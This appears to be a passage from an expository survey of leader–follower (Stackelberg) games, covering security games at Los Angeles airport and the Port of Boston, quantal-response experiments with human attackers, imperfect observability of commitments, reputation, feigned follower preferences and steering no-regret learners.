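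Korzhyk and colleagues proved that the defender's Stackelberg strategy is always a Nash strategy too in a large class of security games, those where a guard who can cover a set of targets can also cover any part of that set. Both strategies hold the attacker's best payoff as low as possible. In a Nash equilibrium, this is because moving a guard always shifts the two sides' payoffs in opposite directions, so the defender faces the same problem as in a zero-sum game whose attacker strikes the targets in different proportions. A Stackelberg leader that left the attacker's best payoff higher than necessary could spread its spare coverage over the attacker's favourite targets, keep them the favourites, and lose less from an attack on any of them.

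A defender who can't tell whether attackers are watching can therefore use the Stackelberg schedule either way. But it also follows that leading doesn't improve the schedule in these games and can help only by influencing which of several equally good targets the attacker strikes.

The leader–follower model still has a practical advantage over the simultaneous game. Korzhyk and colleagues point out that an attacker who sees the odds doesn't need to know the defender's payoffs, whereas the simultaneous game assumes the attacker knows them, which is less plausible for a real attacker.

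The theorem's condition holds at Los Angeles airport, where each police unit covers one place at a time, but not for air marshals, who have to fly complete tours. A marshal could in principle fly one leg as an ordinary passenger, but would then have to commit to doing nothing during a hijacking, and attackers would have to believe that commitment.

When a guard has to cover several targets together, the defender can gain a lot by committing first. In one of Korzhyk and colleagues' examples, a single guard covers either targets 1 and 2 or targets 3 and 4. The attacker never wants to attack 3 or 4, and the defender would much rather face an attack on 1 than on 2.

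| | Defender's payoff if guarded, unguarded | Attacker's payoff if guarded, unguarded |
|---|---|---|
| Target 1 | 10, 9 | 2, 5 |
| Target 2 | −2, −3 | 3, 4 |

Without commitment, the guard always covers targets 1 and 2, since nobody will attack the others. The attacker strikes target 2, and the defender gets −2. A defender who commits first sends the guard to targets 3 and 4 half the time. Those targets don't need protection, but leaving 1 and 2 uncovered half the time gives the attacker the same expected payoff, 3.5, from attacking either one. If the attacker breaks the tie in the defender's favour, the defender gets 9.5.

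Stackelberg schedules that are not also Nash schedules seem to be rare when the attacker strikes only once. Korzhyk and colleagues generated 1,000 random games with ten targets for each of many combinations of guards and bundles. With bundles of two or three targets, fewer than 6% of games had such a schedule, and the share fell to zero as the number of available bundles grew.

The schedules differ much more often when the attacker can strike several targets at once. Suppose an attacker strikes two of three targets and the defender has one guard. If target 1 is struck while unguarded, the attacker gains 3 and the defender loses 11. If it is guarded, the attacker gains 1 and the defender loses 10. For each of the other two targets, the attacker gains 2 and the defender loses 3 if it is struck while unguarded, and neither gains or loses anything if it is guarded.

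Without commitment, the defender never guards target 1, where a guard would reduce the loss from an attack by only 1. The attacker always strikes that target, and the defender's total expected loss is 12.5. A defender that commits first posts the guard at target 1 two-thirds of the time, which makes that target no more attractive than the others. If the attacker then strikes the other two, the expected loss is 5. A guard at target 1 would do little to limit the damage from an attack, but it can deter one if the attacker knows about it in advance. By Dahl's definition, the defender has power over the attacker here only because it can commit.

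### Los Angeles airport

Police at Los Angeles International Airport began using a program called ARMOR (Assistant for Randomized Monitoring Over Routes) in August 2007. It helps them decide when and where to set up vehicle checkpoints on the roads into the airport, and when to patrol each of the eight terminals with bomb-sniffing dogs. The program calculates the best mixed commitment against several possible types of attacker and draws each schedule from it.

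*A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* (Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2010) describes how police ran checkpoints before ARMOR. They set up one a day, left it in place all day and rotated its location in a fixed sequence, regardless of each target's importance. Anyone who worked out the sequence could predict which road would have the checkpoint on a given date. With ARMOR, police moved checkpoints during the day and ran several at once. They could run several because the security budget had also grown, so the software doesn't account for the whole change.

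Taylor and colleagues first compared schedules inside the model. Three dog teams on ARMOR's schedule gave the police a higher expected payoff than six teams assigned uniformly at random. This result assumes that attackers have the payoffs in the model and respond perfectly. Both schedules are random, but the uniform one ignores the value of the targets. Ignoring those values is also why splitting the guard's time evenly doubles the expected loss in the zero-sum game with two targets.

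The payoffs came from interviews with experts, so they could be wrong. When Taylor and colleagues quadrupled the police's loss from a successful attack, the best schedule for one or three checkpoints stayed the same, and the schedule for two changed only slightly. They warn that other changes to the payoffs could alter the schedule much more.

Taylor and colleagues also recalculated the dog patrols' results for attackers who don't break ties between equally good targets in the police's favour, but choose at random or pick the target that hurts the police most. The payoffs hardly changed. If leading helps only through such ties, as Korzhyk and colleagues' theorem implies for an airport like this, then the police probably gained little by leading. The inference isn't exact, because ARMOR allows for several types of attacker and the theorem covers only one.

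Evidence from the airport itself is harder to interpret. In January 2009, police found firearms in seven stops, including one with 16 handguns, four rifles, a pistol and an assault rifle. Pita, Bellamane and colleagues write in *Security Applications* that police reported more arrests for drugs and concealed firearms after they began to use ARMOR. Taylor and colleagues call the January figures encouraging but not conclusive. Police were running more checkpoints than before, which alone would produce more arrests. Someone who drives to an airport with drugs or a gun is also unlikely to be the attacker in the model, who studies the patrols and chooses a target based on them.

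Senior officers said that the airport had become safer, and a team of Israeli transport security experts judged ARMOR a key part of its defences. Officers could override the schedules but rarely did, which suggests that they trusted the program. This also matters for the theory, because police who often changed the schedule to suit themselves would no longer be committed to the probabilities used to generate it.

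The program's most valuable effect would be deterring attacks, but nobody can count attacks that were never attempted. Police could switch the program off on some days and compare the results, but Taylor and colleagues consider this impractical at best and unethical at worst. The comparison might also reveal little about deterrence, because an attacker who plans for months responds to the general policy rather than to whether the software is running on a given day. A comparison over longer periods would have to account for changes in passenger numbers, the economy, world politics and the number of people planning attacks.

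### Attackers who make mistakes

ARMOR's model assumes an attacker who always best responds. Quantal response is a model of a person who chooses better options more often, but not always the best one. Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2013), in *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games*, use the standard formula. If attacking target i has an expected payoff of Uᵢ, the probability of an attack on it is

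qᵢ = exp(λUᵢ) / Σₖ exp(λUₖ),

where the sum runs over all the targets. The number λ measures how accurately the attacker chooses. At λ = 0 it picks at random, and as λ grows its behaviour approaches a best response.

For instance, if the guard never leaves the first of two targets, the attacker gets 0 there and 1 from the second.

| λ | Chance that the attacker strikes the second target |
|---|---|
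| 0 | 50% |
| 0.55 | 63% |
| 1.5 | 82% |
| 4 | 98% |

A value of λ is hard to interpret without the payoffs. If all the payoffs were ten times as large, an attacker with λ = 0.55 would almost never make this mistake.

A defence designed for a perfect attacker can do badly against one that makes mistakes. In the game where the defender loses 5 from an attack on the second target, guarding the first target 75% of the time leaves the attacker indifferent between the two. The defender's expected loss is 0.75 if the attacker chooses the first target, but rises to 3.75 if it chooses the second, which is just as good for the attacker.

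We can protect the defender from an attacker's mistakes by assuming they follow a particular pattern, such as quantal response, and finding the schedule with the lowest expected loss. An alternative called MATCH makes no assumption about how likely each mistake is. It limits the harm any mistake does to the defender to β times the harm it does to the attacker, and chooses the best schedule within that limit. With β = 1, the defender in this game should guard each target half the time. If the attacker then strikes the second target by mistake, the attacker gets 0.5 instead of 1.5 and the defender loses 2.5 instead of 1.5, so each is worse off by 1.

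| Defence | Time at the first target | Loss if the attacker strikes the first target | Loss if it strikes the second | Average loss if λ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect rationality | 75% | 0.75 | 3.75 | 2.25 |
| Quantal response, λ = 1.5 | 53% | 1.41 | 2.65 | 1.67 |
| MATCH, β = 1 | 50% | 1.50 | 2.50 | 1.68 |
| Maximin | 37.5% | 1.88 | 1.88 | 1.88 |

The best defence against a perfect attacker who breaks ties in the defender's favour is the worst of the four against this fallible one. MATCH does almost as well as the quantal-response defence without using λ. Maximin gives the same result whichever target the attacker chooses, but it gains nothing from the attacker's preference for the first target.

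### Experiments with people as attackers

Yang and colleagues tested defences of these kinds in an online game modelled on the Los Angeles terminals. Three guards protected eight gates, and each player chose one gate to open. The screen showed the chance of finding a guard at each gate, the reward for opening an unguarded one and the penalty for getting caught. Players received 50 cents for taking part and gained or lost a cent for every point. They saw their results only at the end.

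The experiment had 70 games, with ten defences for each of seven sets of payoffs. At least 80 people played each game, and each person played 40 of them. The researchers set λ using other people's responses, which gave values of 0.76 and 0.55. They also tested a variant of quantal response that gives extra weight to the least guarded gate, since people seem drawn to it.

All three quantal-response defences beat the perfect-rationality defence by a statistically significant margin in six of the seven sets, and maximin in all seven. They beat COBRA in five sets and did not differ significantly from it in the other two. COBRA is an earlier method that allows for small errors and for people's difficulty in judging odds. Defences based on prospect theory, a psychological model of how people weigh risks and losses, generally did worse than the quantal-response defences.

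COBRA and one of the prospect-theory methods left one gate almost unguarded because it carried a reward of only 1 for the attacker and a penalty of 10. About 10% of players opened it anyway, and the defender lost 6 each time they succeeded.

The perfect-rationality model predicted the wrong gate for about two-thirds of players. Some of them may have been choosing among gates that were equally good for them, in which case the tie-breaking assumption failed more than the rationality assumption. Quantal response was no better at identifying the most popular gate, but it better predicted how players would spread across the gates. The distance between predicted and actual shares, where zero is a perfect match, was about 0.22 for quantal response and 0.76 for perfect rationality.

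In a second experiment, 80 people played 12 games with four new sets of payoffs. The variant with extra weight on the least guarded gate beat ordinary quantal response in the two sets where the defender stood to lose a lot from an attack on that gate. More than 10% of players chose the gate under the ordinary version, and none did under the variant, which gave it more protection. In the other two sets, where the defender would lose only 1 at that gate, the defences did about equally well.

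Quantal response soon lost its lead. In *Modeling Human Adversary Decision Making in Security Games*, Nguyen, Pita and colleagues (2013) report an earlier comparison in which MATCH did significantly better than quantal response over more than 100 sets of payoffs. The experimenters then took 15 sets in which MATCH had won clearly and estimated λ afresh for each. MATCH still won, although nobody had tuned β. Those 15 sets are a hard test for quantal response because it had already done badly on them, but the result does suggest that a poor estimate of λ was not its only problem.

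Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the problem with the formula is its use of expected payoffs. People may choose at random in roughly the way it describes but respond to something else, which a subjective-utility model would use instead. The extra weight on the least guarded gate is a small step toward such a model.

All these players were ordinary people with little money at stake, and in Yang and colleagues' experiments they saw the exact odds on screen. A terrorist group would have to infer the odds from surveillance, and might deliberate for months over a single attack. The experiments are good evidence that a defence against people should leave a margin for error, but they can't show which errors a real attacker would make or how large λ should be.

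### The Port of Boston

In April 2011 the US Coast Guard began scheduling patrols in the Port of Boston with PROTECT, a system that uses the quantal response model. *A Deployed Quantal Response-Based Patrol Planning System for the U.S. Coast Guard* (An, Ordóñez and colleagues, 2013) describes this as the model's first real use in security. By 2013 the Coast Guard was also testing PROTECT in New York.

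Each schedule gives a boat its departure time, the areas to visit in order and what to do in each one. Every patrol must return to base within a time limit, so crews can either visit many areas briefly or spend longer in a few. Hired risk analysts set the value of each target based on the possible deaths, injuries and economic damage. The designers first planned routes from target to target, but then grouped nearby targets into nine areas to avoid micromanaging the crews.

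The designers had no attackers from whom to estimate λ. With the Boston payoffs, an attacker with λ = 0.5 would choose targets almost at random, while one with λ = 4 would nearly always strike the same target. Coast Guard experts on terrorism advised using a broad range of values. The designers chose 1.5 because it gave the best average result over values from 0.5 to 4.

PROTECT treats the game as zero-sum, for simplicity. The Coast Guard would therefore gain nothing by leading against a perfect attacker, and it can improve on its equilibrium payoff only if the attacker makes mistakes. In the zero-sum game with targets worth 3 and 1, the best schedule against an attacker with λ = 1.5 guards the first target about 84% of the time and lowers the expected loss from 0.75 to 0.71. But if the attacker turns out to make no mistakes, it strikes the second target and the loss rises to 0.84.

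In simulations based on Boston, PROTECT's schedule did better than one designed for a perfectly rational attacker over the range of λ that the designers thought plausible. Its advantage grew when they allowed for crews missing some planned coverage. Because the simulated attackers all followed the quantal-response formula, the simulations tested the effect of errors in λ but not of errors in the formula itself.

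According to patrol records, patrols before PROTECT were scarce on one day of the week and peaked on another, and the more valuable areas did not consistently get more visits. Afterwards, patrols were no longer scarce on any day, and the more valuable areas got more visits throughout the week. An observer could easily have exploited the old pattern, so this is an improvement, though a simpler random schedule weighted by the value of each area might also have achieved it.

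Even the people using the system found it hard to recognise randomness. One complained that over 60 days no patrol had started at 4 a.m. or 4 p.m. If 60 patrols each start at an hour drawn at random from 24, any given hour has about an 8% chance of never being chosen, so on average about two hours will have no patrols. An attacker who watched for two months might also notice the gap and wrongly conclude that those hours were safe.

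The Coast Guard also formed a team of mock attackers, who assessed the port as someone linked to al-Qaeda might. The team judged that the patrols deterred attacks better after PROTECT than before. An and colleagues give no figures for this, and the team was not independent, because it also advised crews on how to patrol.

That advice makes the remaining evidence hard to attribute. There were no documented reports of illicit activity in the port before PROTECT, but crews filed some afterwards. *PROTECT*, an earlier account by An, Shieh and colleagues, takes these reports as support for the model. The number of boats had not increased, so extra resources, a possible explanation in Los Angeles, can't explain the reports. But better schedules, better-trained crews and a greater readiness to file reports would each increase the number of reports, and none of the reports shows how a terrorist would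 have responded to the patrols.

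## What happens when leader and follower know less than the model assumes?

In the Port of Boston, an attacker would have to estimate the odds of a patrol from the patrols they saw, and the Coast Guard had to guess how attackers choose. The basic leader–follower model leaves out both difficulties. If the follower observes the leader's choice slightly inaccurately, the leader can in theory lose its whole advantage. If the leader has to infer the follower's payoffs from the follower's behavior, the follower can gain by acting as if it had different ones.

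### A slightly blurred view

Models of commitment usually assume that one player moves first and that the other sees the move perfectly. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, separated these assumptions and concluded that even a slight error in what the second player sees eliminates the first mover's advantage. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, works through Bagwell's example numerically.

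| | S | C |
|---|---|---|
| **S** | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| **C** | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

This game is strategically the same as the two-by-two game from earlier sections. S replaces B and R, C replaces T and L, and each of the leader's payoffs is 2 higher. Without commitment, both players therefore choose C and get 4, while a leader that can commit to S gets 5.

Now suppose the leader moves first and can't reverse its choice, but the follower receives a signal of that choice that is wrong one time in a hundred. We can check whether the leader could play S for certain in equilibrium.

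1. The follower expects S. If it receives a signal of C, it concludes that the signal is wrong, because the leader never plays C.
2. The follower therefore plays S whatever the signal.
3. The leader then does better to play C, which gives it 6 rather than 5.

So there is no such equilibrium. If the leader plays C for certain, the follower dismisses any signal of S as an error and plays C. The leader can't gain by switching to S, because the follower wouldn't respond. Both playing C is therefore the only equilibrium in which neither player randomises, and the leader gets 4, the same as without commitment. The argument holds even if the signal is wrong only one time in a million. With a perfect signal it fails at the first step, because a follower that sees C knows the leader has played C, even if it expected S.

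Van Damme and Hurkens objected in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (1997) that this result depends on leaving out mixed strategies. Bagwell's game has two more equilibria in which the players randomise. With an error rate of 1%, the three equilibria are as follows.

| | Leader plays S | Follower plays S after a signal of S | Follower plays S after a signal of C | Leader's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
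| No commitment | never | never | never | 4 |
| Low commitment | 1% | 51% | never | 4.01 |
| High commitment | 99% | always | 49% | 4.99 |

In the high-commitment equilibrium, when the follower sees a signal of C, the leader is equally likely to have played C or to have played S and been misreported. The follower is therefore indifferent between S and C, and it plays S about half the time, which makes the leader indifferent too. If the error rate is ε, the leader plays S with probability 1 − ε, and the follower responds to a signal of C by playing S with probability (1 − 4ε)/(2 − 4ε). As ε shrinks, the leader's payoff approaches 5.

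Turocy finds that a high-commitment equilibrium exists as long as the signal is at least 75% accurate. At exactly 75%, the follower can trust every signal, and the leader raises the chance that the follower plays S from 25% to 75% by playing S. This adds 1 to the leader's expected payoff, which equals the amount the leader loses by playing S.

*Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) extends the reply to games with several leaders and followers. Except in games with special payoffs, a game with a little noise always has an equilibrium close to at least one of the outcomes that backward induction gives without noise.

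### Which equilibrium would players reach?

Van Damme and Hurkens also proposed a theory of how rational players choose among equilibria, and it selects the one with high commitment. Oechssler and Schlag (1997), in *An Evolutionary Analysis of Bagwell's Example*, asked which equilibrium would emerge in a population where successful strategies spread, and their answer was less favourable to commitment.

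Without noise, the evolutionary processes studied tend to favour the Stackelberg outcome. With noise, a population in which everyone plays C returns to that state after any small disturbance, and the range of starting points that lead there does not shrink to zero as the noise does. The high-commitment equilibrium is less stable. In the standard model, where a strategy spreads in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the average, a population near this equilibrium can circle it forever.

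Oechssler and Schlag also looked at finite populations in which people occasionally change strategy at random. If these changes are rare and the population is larger than 1/ε, where ε is the error rate, everyone plays C almost all the time. With an error rate of 1%, a population of just over 100 is enough. Only one of the processes they examined always leads to the Stackelberg outcome under noise. In that process, people continuously adjust toward a best response to the whole population's play, which Oechssler and Schlag consider somewhat unrealistic.

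Students in Berlin behaved quite differently. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, had them play a version of the two-by-two game in which the leader received 1.60 German marks per point. Each student kept the same role throughout, met a new partner every round and learned each round's result. Numbered chips drawn from an urn determined whether the follower got a false signal.

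| Chance of a false signal | Leaders who played S in the first round | Leaders who played S in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 1% | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 10%, five rounds | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 10%, ten rounds | 3 of 11 | 9 of 11 |

When the signal had 10% noise, leaders were cautious at first, but with practice most of them played S. Oddly, the leaders with a perfect signal made the least progress. Huck and Müller, who watched the sessions, think these students understood the game after two rounds and then got bored.

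Leaders could learn to play S because followers mostly believed the signal. Followers who received a noisy signal of S answered with C only 16 times in 212. Huck and Müller conclude that experienced players may have reached the high-commitment equilibrium, but their evidence is weaker for followers, few of whom received a signal of C in the final rounds. Over all rounds, followers who received that signal played S only about one time in seven. The equilibrium requires 49% with the low noise and 38% with the high noise, so simple trust describes their behaviour better.

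Trusting the signal was also the best response to how the leaders played. A signal of C is more likely to be true than false whenever leaders play C more often than signals are wrong, as they did in all but one of the noisy rounds. Bagwell's argument requires the follower to be certain of the leader's choice, and these followers had no reason to be.

Oechssler and Schlag report a result by Adolph (1996) that commitment recovers its value if players sometimes slip when carrying out their choices. In Bagwell's game, these slips must be more common than false signals. Suppose a leader who means to play S plays C by accident 2% of the time, and signals are wrong 1% of the time. An unexpected signal of C is then about twice as likely to come from a slip as from a signal error, so the follower does best to believe it. Because the follower believes the signals, the leader does best to aim for S.

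### When looking costs something

Sometimes a follower can see the leader's choice perfectly, but only by paying for market research or surveillance. *The Fragility of Commitment* (Morgan and Vardy, 2013) shows that in many standard games, even a small cost of looking leads to the same equilibrium payoffs as if the follower couldn't look at all. These games include markets in which firms choose outputs or prices. *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly* reaches the same conclusion for contests in which the follower can pay to see how much effort the leader made.

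The reasoning is similar to Bagwell's. A follower who is sure that the leader will play S learns nothing by looking and so won't pay to look. But a leader who knows that nobody is looking will play C.

With only two actions, there is again an equilibrium in which both players randomise. Suppose looking lowers the follower's payoff by 0.01 in Bagwell's game. In this equilibrium, the leader plays C one time in a hundred, and the follower looks half the time and otherwise assumes the leader played S. The leader then gets 5 on average, which is its full Stackelberg payoff.

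Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014), in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*, argue that the negative results are fragile because nobody is ever completely sure what another person will do. The follower may doubt the leader's rationality, preferences or beliefs. In Bagwell's game, a follower who thinks there is a 5% chance that the leader will play C gains 0.05 on average by looking, because it can then match the leader in those cases too, so it should look if doing so costs less than 0.05. Morgan and Vardy likewise find that commitment regains its value if players make mistakes in the way the quantal response model describes.

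The follower doesn't even have to look every time. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer analyse a game in which the follower sees the leader's choice either perfectly or not at all, and the leader knows only the probability, p, that it sees. With Bagwell's payoffs, suppose a follower who doesn't see the choice assumes that it is S. If the leader plays S, it gets 5. If it plays C, it gets 4 when the follower sees this and 6 when it doesn't, or 6 − 2p on average. The leader therefore keeps to S if p is at least one half. (In Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer's own example, which has different payoffs, p must be at least three quarters.)

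A follower who sees the leader's move perfectly half the time can sustain the leader's advantage without any randomising, but one who always gets a 99% accurate signal can't. If the leader unexpectedly plays C, a follower who sees the move responds to it, while one with a noisy signal assumes the signal is wrong and responds to the move it expected.

### Reputation in place of a binding commitment

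A leader with a long record may not need to bind itself or show its choice in advance. Fudenberg and Levine (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, study a long-lived player who meets a series of opponents. Each plays once, at the same time as the long-lived player, and knows what that player did in every earlier round. The opponents also think the player may be a type that always takes the same action, whatever its interests.

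Suppose the long-lived player is the leader in Bagwell's game, and followers initially assign a probability of 0.001 to its being a committed type that always plays S. A follower plays C only if it thinks the chance of S is at most one half. If a follower plays C and the leader plays S, Bayes' rule at least doubles the probability that later followers assign to the committed type. This probability can double only nine times, since a tenth doubling would take it from 0.512 to more than 1. So if an ordinary leader plays S every time, at most nine followers will play C against it.

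The leader gets 3 in each of those rounds and 5 in all the others. Over N rounds, it averages at least 5 − 18/N, which is 4.82 for 100 rounds. If there are 18 rounds or fewer, this guarantee is no better than the 4 it would get by playing C.

The leader also needs patience, because the losses may all come at the start. If it values each round 99% as much as the one before, always playing S is worth at least 4.83 per round. At 90%, the guaranteed minimum is only 3.77, so building a reputation may not be worthwhile.

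These conditions fit a police force that patrols for years and faces attackers who strike once. They fit less well if the same follower keeps coming back, because that follower has a reason to hold out, hoping the leader will give up. It also takes longer to build a reputation for a mixed strategy than for a single action.

### Learning the follower's payoffs

A leader who doesn't know what the follower wants can try different commitments and watch the responses. In the two-by-two game, the leader wants to play T as often as it can without making the follower switch from R to L. To find the switching point, it can try a 50% chance of T, then 25% or 75% depending on the response, and so on. Each trial halves the remaining range, so ten trials locate the switching point to within a tenth of a percentage point.

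*Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar, 2025) points out that the leader doesn't need to know the follower's exact payoffs, only which mixtures make each of the follower's actions a best response. In larger games, each action has its own many-sided region of mixtures, and the leader's best commitment is generally at a corner of one of these regions.

Estimates of the boundaries are never exact, and errors on one side reduce the leader's payoff much more than errors on the other. If the leader in the two-by-two game plays T slightly too rarely, it gets slightly less than 3.5. If it plays T slightly too often, the follower switches to L and the leader gets about 1.5. Zhang and colleagues therefore have the leader stay a small distance on the safe side of its estimated boundary.

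### Feigned preferences

A follower who knows that the leader is learning can mislead the leader. If the follower in the two-by-two game plays L in every trial, the leader concludes that the follower always prefers L and so plays T. The leader then gets 2 instead of 3.5, and the follower gets 1 instead of ½.

The follower can do about as well with a pretence that hurts the leader less. If it plays R only when the leader is almost certain to play B, the leader commits to playing B almost always and gets about 3, while the follower again gets about 1.

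Birmpas and colleagues proved that in games written as tables, a follower who can claim to have any payoffs can bring about any outcome that gives the leader at least its maximin value (described in Chen, Deng and Li, 2022, *Optimal Private Payoff Manipulation against Commitment in Extensive-form Games*). The follower can't push the leader any lower, because the leader can always commit to its maximin strategy. In the two-by-two game, T guarantees the leader 2, and the leader gets only that minimum when the follower pretends always to prefer L.

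This is close to Averboukh's theorem on response rules with the roles reversed. Under that theorem, a leader can bring about any outcome that gives the follower at least what the follower can guarantee itself. Here, a follower who feigns payoffs has in effect committed to a response rule, and the leader, unaware of the reversal, does what is best for itself given that rule.

Chen and colleagues extend the analysis to games in which players move in turn. If the leader can commit only to single actions, the follower can again bring about any outcome that gives the leader at least its maximin value. If the leader can also randomise, the follower can bring about an outcome only under stricter and more complicated conditions. Surprisingly, the follower still gains at least as much by deceiving a leader who can randomise as by deceiving one who can't.

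A more cautious follower may want a pretence that leaves the leader only one best commitment, in case the leader breaks a tie against the follower's interests. Such a follower can sometimes get close to the best payoff but not reach it. In all the cases Chen and colleagues study, a computer can find the best pretence, or one very close to it, in reasonable time.

Online shops learn from customers' purchases how much each is willing to pay, and some customers have responded by changing credit cards. Chen and colleagues, who give this as a practical example, think a shop may fail to notice such tricks even if it is fully rational, because it deals with so many customers at once.

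In these models, the follower reports false payoffs and the leader believes them. Araldo, Mayer and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Manipulation within Personalized Incentive Policies*, argue that this makes deception look too easy. They model a public authority that offers each person a subsidy for making a more sustainable choice, such as taking public transport instead of driving. The authority offers more to people who need more persuasion and identifies them from their past choices, so anyone who wants a larger subsidy than they need has to behave like a person who needs it.

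For example, suppose a commuter values taking the bus $2 a day more than driving, so she would take it without a subsidy. The authority pays people who prefer driving $3 for each day they take the bus, which they do half the time. If she could get this subsidy just by claiming to prefer driving, she would gain an extra $3 a day. But to pass as someone who prefers driving, she has to drive half the time. She then gets $5 on bus days and nothing on the others, an average of $2.50 a day, only 50 cents more than she would get by being honest. If people who prefer driving took the bus on fewer than two days in five, she would lose by imitating them.

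Araldo and colleagues prove an upper limit on what a person can gain by such imitation. The limit becomes tighter as different kinds of people become harder to tell apart, because someone who gives up their preferred choices to imitate another kind of person can't be sure that the authority will notice. The authority's uncertainty makes its subsidies less accurate, but also makes deception less attractive. They illustrate this effect with simulations based on London travel data.

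For their result, Araldo and colleagues assume that people choose partly at random and that a deceiver always imitates the same kind of person. A deceiver who could change the pretence from day to day might gain more, though they think that allowing for this would be too pessimistic for policies of this kind.

Deception can also harm the deceiver less than it harms the commuter, who loses by pretending every day she drives. The follower in the two-by-two game loses only while the leader is still experimenting. When the leader tries a 25% chance of T, for instance, the follower gets ¼ from L instead of ¾ from R. Once the leader has settled on T, L really is the follower's best response, and it no longer has to pretend. If the game goes on long enough, the follower more than makes up for its earlier losses.

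### Followers that learn

Many automated agents, such as bidding programs in advertising auctions, adjust to what has worked in the past rather than best responding to an announced strategy. One measure of such a learner's performance is its regret, which is the total payoff it would have earned by playing the best single action every round, minus what it actually earned. A no-regret learner is one whose average regret per round shrinks toward zero, whatever its opponent does.

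A leader can steer a no-regret learner without announcing anything. In the two-by-two game, if the leader plays T with probability 0.49 in every round, the learner earns an average of 0.51 from R and 0.49 from L. Each time it plays L, it adds an average of 0.02 to its regret. For its average regret to approach zero, it has to play L less and less often, and the leader's average payoff approaches 3.49.

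This can take a long time. The total regret of a good learning method typically grows with the square root of the number of rounds. If regret equals the square root, the learner could still play L in half of the first 10,000 rounds, but in only 5% of the first million.

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) proved in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* that, under mild conditions, a leader who knows the learner's payoffs can always secure roughly the leader's Stackelberg value. They also showed that the leader can sometimes get more if the learner has at least three actions and favours whichever has the best record so far. The following game shows how.

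| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, −2 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 1 | −2, 0 | 0, −2 |

The leader's Stackelberg value here is 0. The leader can gain only if the follower plays Middle, and Middle is a best response only when the chance of Top is between one third and two thirds. Even at two thirds, the leader's losses from Bottom cancel its gains from Top.

Suppose the follower is a learner that always plays the action with the best record so far. The leader plays Bottom for 100 rounds and then Top for 200.

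- While the leader plays Bottom, Left has the best record. The learner gains 100 in total and the leader gets nothing.
- For the next 50 rounds, the learner keeps playing Left because of its past success. It loses the 100 it had gained, and the leader still gets nothing.
- For the last 150 rounds, Middle has the best record. The leader gets 1 in every round and the learner gets 0.

The leader averages ½ per round, well above its Stackelberg value. The learner still has no regret, because no single action would have earned it more than its total of 0. The leader profits because the learner responds to the average of past play after the leader has already changed its play. Standard no-regret methods also randomise to some extent, but many of them follow past records closely enough for a leader to profit in the same way.

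A learner can protect itself by also keeping its swap regret low. Swap regret measures how much more the learner could have earned by replacing one action with another every time it played the first. In the example, replacing Middle with Right would have earned the learner 150 more. *Online Stackelberg Optimization via Nonlinear Control* (Brown, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden, 2024) notes that a leader can't get more than its Stackelberg value against a learner with no swap regret. If a learner has only two actions, ordinary no-regret learning already gives this protection, so the leader in the two-by-two game can't average more than 3.5 in the long run.

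A leader who doesn't know the learner's payoffs may not even get its Stackelberg value. Zhang and colleagues prove this with two games that differ only in the learner's payoffs. For any method the leader uses, some no-regret learner keeps the leader below its Stackelberg value by a fixed average amount per round in one of the two games, however long they play. The leader can't learn the payoffs accurately enough because a no-regret learner can sometimes play misleadingly, as long as the average payoff it loses per round by doing so shrinks toward zero.

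The leader can do better if it knows how the learner adapts. Zhang and colleagues show that the leader can learn what it needs from a learner with two actions if every adjustment the learner makes improves the learner's payoff, or from a learner with more actions if it uses a particular updating formula whose settings the leader knows. The leader explores for a small part of the game, then commits to a cautious version of its best mixture. Zhang and colleagues also cite earlier work suggesting that a leader can learn to steer a learner that keeps its regret low over every stretch of play. Such a learner has less room to mislead the leader because it can't make up for a long pretence later.

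When both sides learn, the one that adapts more slowly may end up leading. Brown and colleagues cite research by Zrnic and colleagues on strategic classification, in which people change their behaviour to get a better decision from an automated system. Either side can become the leader in the long run, depending on their relative learning speeds. For example, if a bank revises its credit-scoring rule once a year, applicants have time to adapt to it, so the bank is in effect committed to the rule and leads. If the bank updates its rule every day and applicants change their habits slowly, the applicants lead and the bank responds.

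## What have machines gained by leading people in experiments and on the road?

In experiments, machines that adapt quickly tend to follow people, like the bank that updates its scoring rule every day. Researchers have found rules that let a machine lead instead, sometimes so well that people who choose what is best for themselves still produce exactly the outcome that is best for the machine. People are harder to lead when they can see that they are getting a poor deal, or when they meet the same machine many times.

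### Machines that adapt quickly end up following

Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, asked people to move a cursor left or right to make a bar on the screen as short as possible. The bar showed the person's cost, which depended on the cursor's position, h, and on a number, m, that a machine chose and the person couldn't see. The machine had a different cost, which also depended on both. The two costs were

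- for the person, ½h² + (7/30)m² − ⅓hm + (2/15)h − (22/75)m + 12/125
- for the machine, ½m² + h² − hm.

Both players want a low cost, so in the table below, which follows from these formulas, smaller numbers are better.

| Outcome | h | m | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Person leads, machine best responds | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
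| Machine's optimum | 0 | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |
| Person's optimum | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.185 |

In the first experiment, the machine used gradient descent, repeatedly changing m in whatever direction reduced its own cost. Twenty people each played 14 trials, two at each of seven speeds. At the slowest setting, m stayed at −0.2 throughout. At the fastest, the machine went straight to its best response, m = h. People ended up near the Nash equilibrium with the slowest machine, but with the fastest they ended up near the outcome where the person leads.

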